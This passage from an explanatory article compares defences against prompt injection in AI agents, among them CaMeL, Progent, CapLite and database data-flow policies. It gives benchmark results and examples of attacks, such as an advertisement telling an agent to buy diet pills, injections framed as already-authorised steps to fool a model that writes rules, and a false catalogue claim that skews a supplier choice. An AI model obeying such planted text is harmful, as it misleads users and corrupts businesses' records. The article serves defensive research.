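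Software could restore some of this feedback safely. In a related design from the same paper, a model reads an untrusted document but can pass on only a value of a fixed type, such as a number, and ordinary software checks the type. If the SQL agent received just the number of rows, it could detect that the Northway query had failed. An attacker who could add rows might still influence that number, but couldn't put an instruction in it.

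Hiding the data doesn't protect against a hostile user, who can still ask for harmful Python code. To limit the harm, *Design Patterns* recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox doesn't make the agent less useful, but information can still leave through the analysis and charts the agent produces. Asking the user to approve every step would be impractical because the number of approval requests grows with every question, repetition and query.

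### CaMeL: planning before reading

The SQL agent keeps outside text away from every model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, lets one model read such text but keeps it away from the model that plans. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent into a model with tools and a model that reads untrusted text. Suppose a shop employee gives the agent the address of the courier's depot and asks it to email the depot the directions in an order's delivery note.

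1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It sees no stored data. It writes a short program that fetches the order, extracts the directions from the note and emails them to the depot.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the order.
3. A separate model reads the note and extracts the directions. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter has kept track of where each value came from and who may read it. It checks this against a policy before it sends the email.

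A hostile note can still corrupt the directions, but it can't add a step that reads the customer table. It also can't change the recipient, because the program took the address from the request.

According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Its designers also demonstrated two indirect ways to leak information without a forbidden tool call, one of which works through errors that an attacker can trigger.

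The loss of usefulness is often larger than in those figures. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced task completion more than any other defence on four of their five models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate on newly generated cases from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

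The choice between those two depends on what the agent can access. The filter could be the better choice for an assistant that can look up only one customer's orders, but it would be a poor choice for an agent with access to the whole customer table, especially as PromptArmor let through 93% of adapted attacks in the tests described in the previous section.

CaMeL requires developers to describe the format of a tool's output in advance, because the planning model has to write code that handles the output before anyone has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as modest work that a developer does once for each set of tools. It should be easier still for a database, whose columns already have names and types. Running costs vary with the kind of agent. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for 17 tasks,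 or about 32 cents a task, with up to five attempts at each. An extra check on the structure of the page raised the total to $11.57.

### When a model writes the rules

Ordinary software enforces the restrictions in CaMeL and similar systems, but in several of these systems a model chooses the restrictions. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a list of permitted tools and arguments. A model writes that list from the user's request and can update it during the task.

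Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested how well this works when the model is small in *CapLite*. They ran four such defences (CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT) on 15 open models, most small enough to run on a single machine. IPIGuard and DRIFT have the model plan its tool calls before it reads any results, then check later calls against the plan. The researchers also tested their own design, CapLite.

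| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

When a model writes the list of permitted actions, a mistake in the list may permit the attack. In CaMeL, the model writes the program but people wrote the rules about where data may go, so a mistake usually stops the task instead. On one model, 68% of CaMeL's runs ended without a working program.

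Larger models didn't write safer lists. Among the Qwen3 models, the success rate of attacks against Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest, while the undefended agents also became easier to steer. CaMeL's programs did improve with model size in the Gemma family, where the share of runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3%. A strong commercial model would probably lose fewer tasks than the table shows.

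CapLite handles the rules in software instead of leaving them to the model. The software works out from the tool descriptions which tools change something. The model must commit to every change before it reads any outside text, and each recipient, amount or record number must appear in the user's own request. This is secure but inflexible. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the amount is in the file rather than in the request, so CapLite has to ask the user to confirm it. Xu and colleagues left such questions unanswered in their test and counted those tasks as failures.

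### The June 2026 evaluation

Most published results for these defences come from tests with ready-made attacks. Defences in the model had looked strong in the same kind of test until attackers adapted. In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tried an adapted attack on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo: banking, the workplace chat service Slack, and office work such as email and calendars. They combined these tasks with every injected goal and ran the whole study three times.

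Their adapted attack targeted the one part of Progent that depends on a model. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the list of permitted actions.

| Part of AgentDojo | No defence, ready-made attack | Progent, ready-made attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
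| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack did no better than the ready-made one, but it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The zeros for office work are not evidence for or against Progent, because even the undefended agent read the injected instructions there and carried on with its task. With the defence, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under the ready-made attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and made about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers are from LaunchSafe, a company building its own tools on this kind of defence.

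Ma and colleagues' test is stronger evidence, because their software kept rewriting its attacks. Five defences had kept the ready-made attack's success rate close to zero on GPT-4o-mini. Rewriting brought the rate back up against all of them except Progent, which still let through 7.7% of the rewritten attacks. Adapted attacks had beaten most defences in the model more than 90% of the time, so enforcement outside the model looks harder to defeat. Neither study tried the most powerful kind of attack, in which software uses the model's internal values to optimise the text. Narisetty and colleagues also did not test an attack that uses only tools the agent is already allowed to use.

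### Following data through the database

The designs so far control an agent from the outside. With data flow control, the database itself tracks which rows contribute to each result and applies a policy to them. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* introduced an early version in December 2025. To keep planted text out of prompts, every row gets a column called `sanitized`. The value is false for anything that a user or an agent writes, and becomes true once the row has passed some check. The shop could then set this policy:

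```
POLICY OVER orders
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The check applies to every query that uses the orders table. The function `bool_and` returns true only if every row behind a result has passed the check; otherwise, the database leaves that result out. Software enforces this by rewriting the agent's query, much as LangShield does, so the agent can write any query.

The policy is too strict for some work. If the Leeds analyst asks for the number of late deliveries, thousands of orders contribute to the answer, and a single unchecked order removes the total, even though the total contains no delivery notes. The shop could keep the notes in a separate table, so that orders without notes need no check. The policy also depends on the accuracy of the check. If the check is a detector that misses a cleverly worded instruction, the database will pass that instruction to the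 model.

Speed is less of a problem. Tracking the source of every result usually slows queries a lot, but Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, avoid storing that history and report almost no slowdown on average across five database systems, though one benchmark query became noticeably slower. In another test, the policy and GPT-5.2 each checked 1,000 updates, about 30% of which broke a rule on how a record's status may change. Both classified every update correctly, and the policy was about a hundred times faster.

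That version covers one query at a time, so it can lose track of text that passes through several steps. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to an agent's tool calls in September. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. The shopping site emails a verification code, and while looking for it the agent reads an advertisement that tells it to buy diet pills as well. The purchase request for the pills looks normal, but the software detects that the product number came from an email instead of the order history and blocks the purchase.

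The defence also tells the agent why it blocked an action. With Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark based on AgentDojo, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. A message that named the broken rule and pointed to permitted data raised the completion rate by 6.5%, above the rate with no defence, while a general warning reduced it by 10.5% and ending the task at the first violation reduced it by 36.2%. Attacks almost never succeeded in any of these versions, so an operator can make a restriction easier to work with without weakening it.

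Summers and colleagues measured the zero against only one ready-made attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the policies with the benchmark's tasks in view. When the hostile instruction was in the same document as the information the agent needed, they used a model to look for instructions, and that model can fail like any other detector.

### Harm without a forbidden action

A steered agent confined to permitted actions can still do damage through its answers and the updates it is supposed to make, so restrictions in code are not enough on their own.

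The simplest attack that blocking tool calls cannot stop is a misleading summary. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) excludes this from the scope of its defence because a wrong summary involves no tool call that software could block. CapLite also does nothing to prevent an injection that asks only for a certain sentence in the agent's answer. Xu and colleagues therefore left one AgentDojo goal of this kind out of their count of zero successful attacks. The same limit applies to Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing network requests to keep private data from leaking. In a description quoted by Willison, OpenAI acknowledges that injected text could still affect the accuracy of a response.

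Defences in the model help here because a model that treats a planted instruction as ordinary text will write an accurate summary. They help less when the planted text contains false information but no instruction. *SPIDES* (2026) tested browser agents against both kinds of attack. One defence still failed against false data 43.3% to 63.3% of the time, depending on the model. These rates are rough because the benchmark has only six such scenarios, compared with 50 for injected instructions.

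An authorised update can also be wrong. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) studies "task tampering", in which the attacker influences a decision that the user's task already involves. The attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a seller, and can write only where sellers normally write. Suppose the shop asks an agent to choose a supplier of cardboard boxes and record the choice. One supplier falsely states in its catalogue that its rivals' boxes failed a safety test. The agent believes this and records that supplier, even though it charges more. The agent has used the right tool, the supplier number is valid, and the parameterised query stores it correctly. CaMeL might not block the update either, because the task requires the agent to base its choice on the catalogues.

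The attacker only has to guess that some agent will read the catalogue before choosing a supplier, and doesn't need to know exactly what the shop will ask.

The shop can limit the damage with ordinary business rules, such as a maximum price, a second source for safety claims, or a person's approval for large contracts. People review requests more carefully when they receive few of them, so the shop should require approval only for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse. It should also record what the agent read and changed, so that someone can find and undo a bad decision.

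The remedy for Smith's parcel is simpler, because the shop's page can show the order's status directly from the database, next to the assistant's reply. If a hostile note makes the assistant tell Smith that the parcel is lost, Smith can still see that it left the warehouse on Tuesday.
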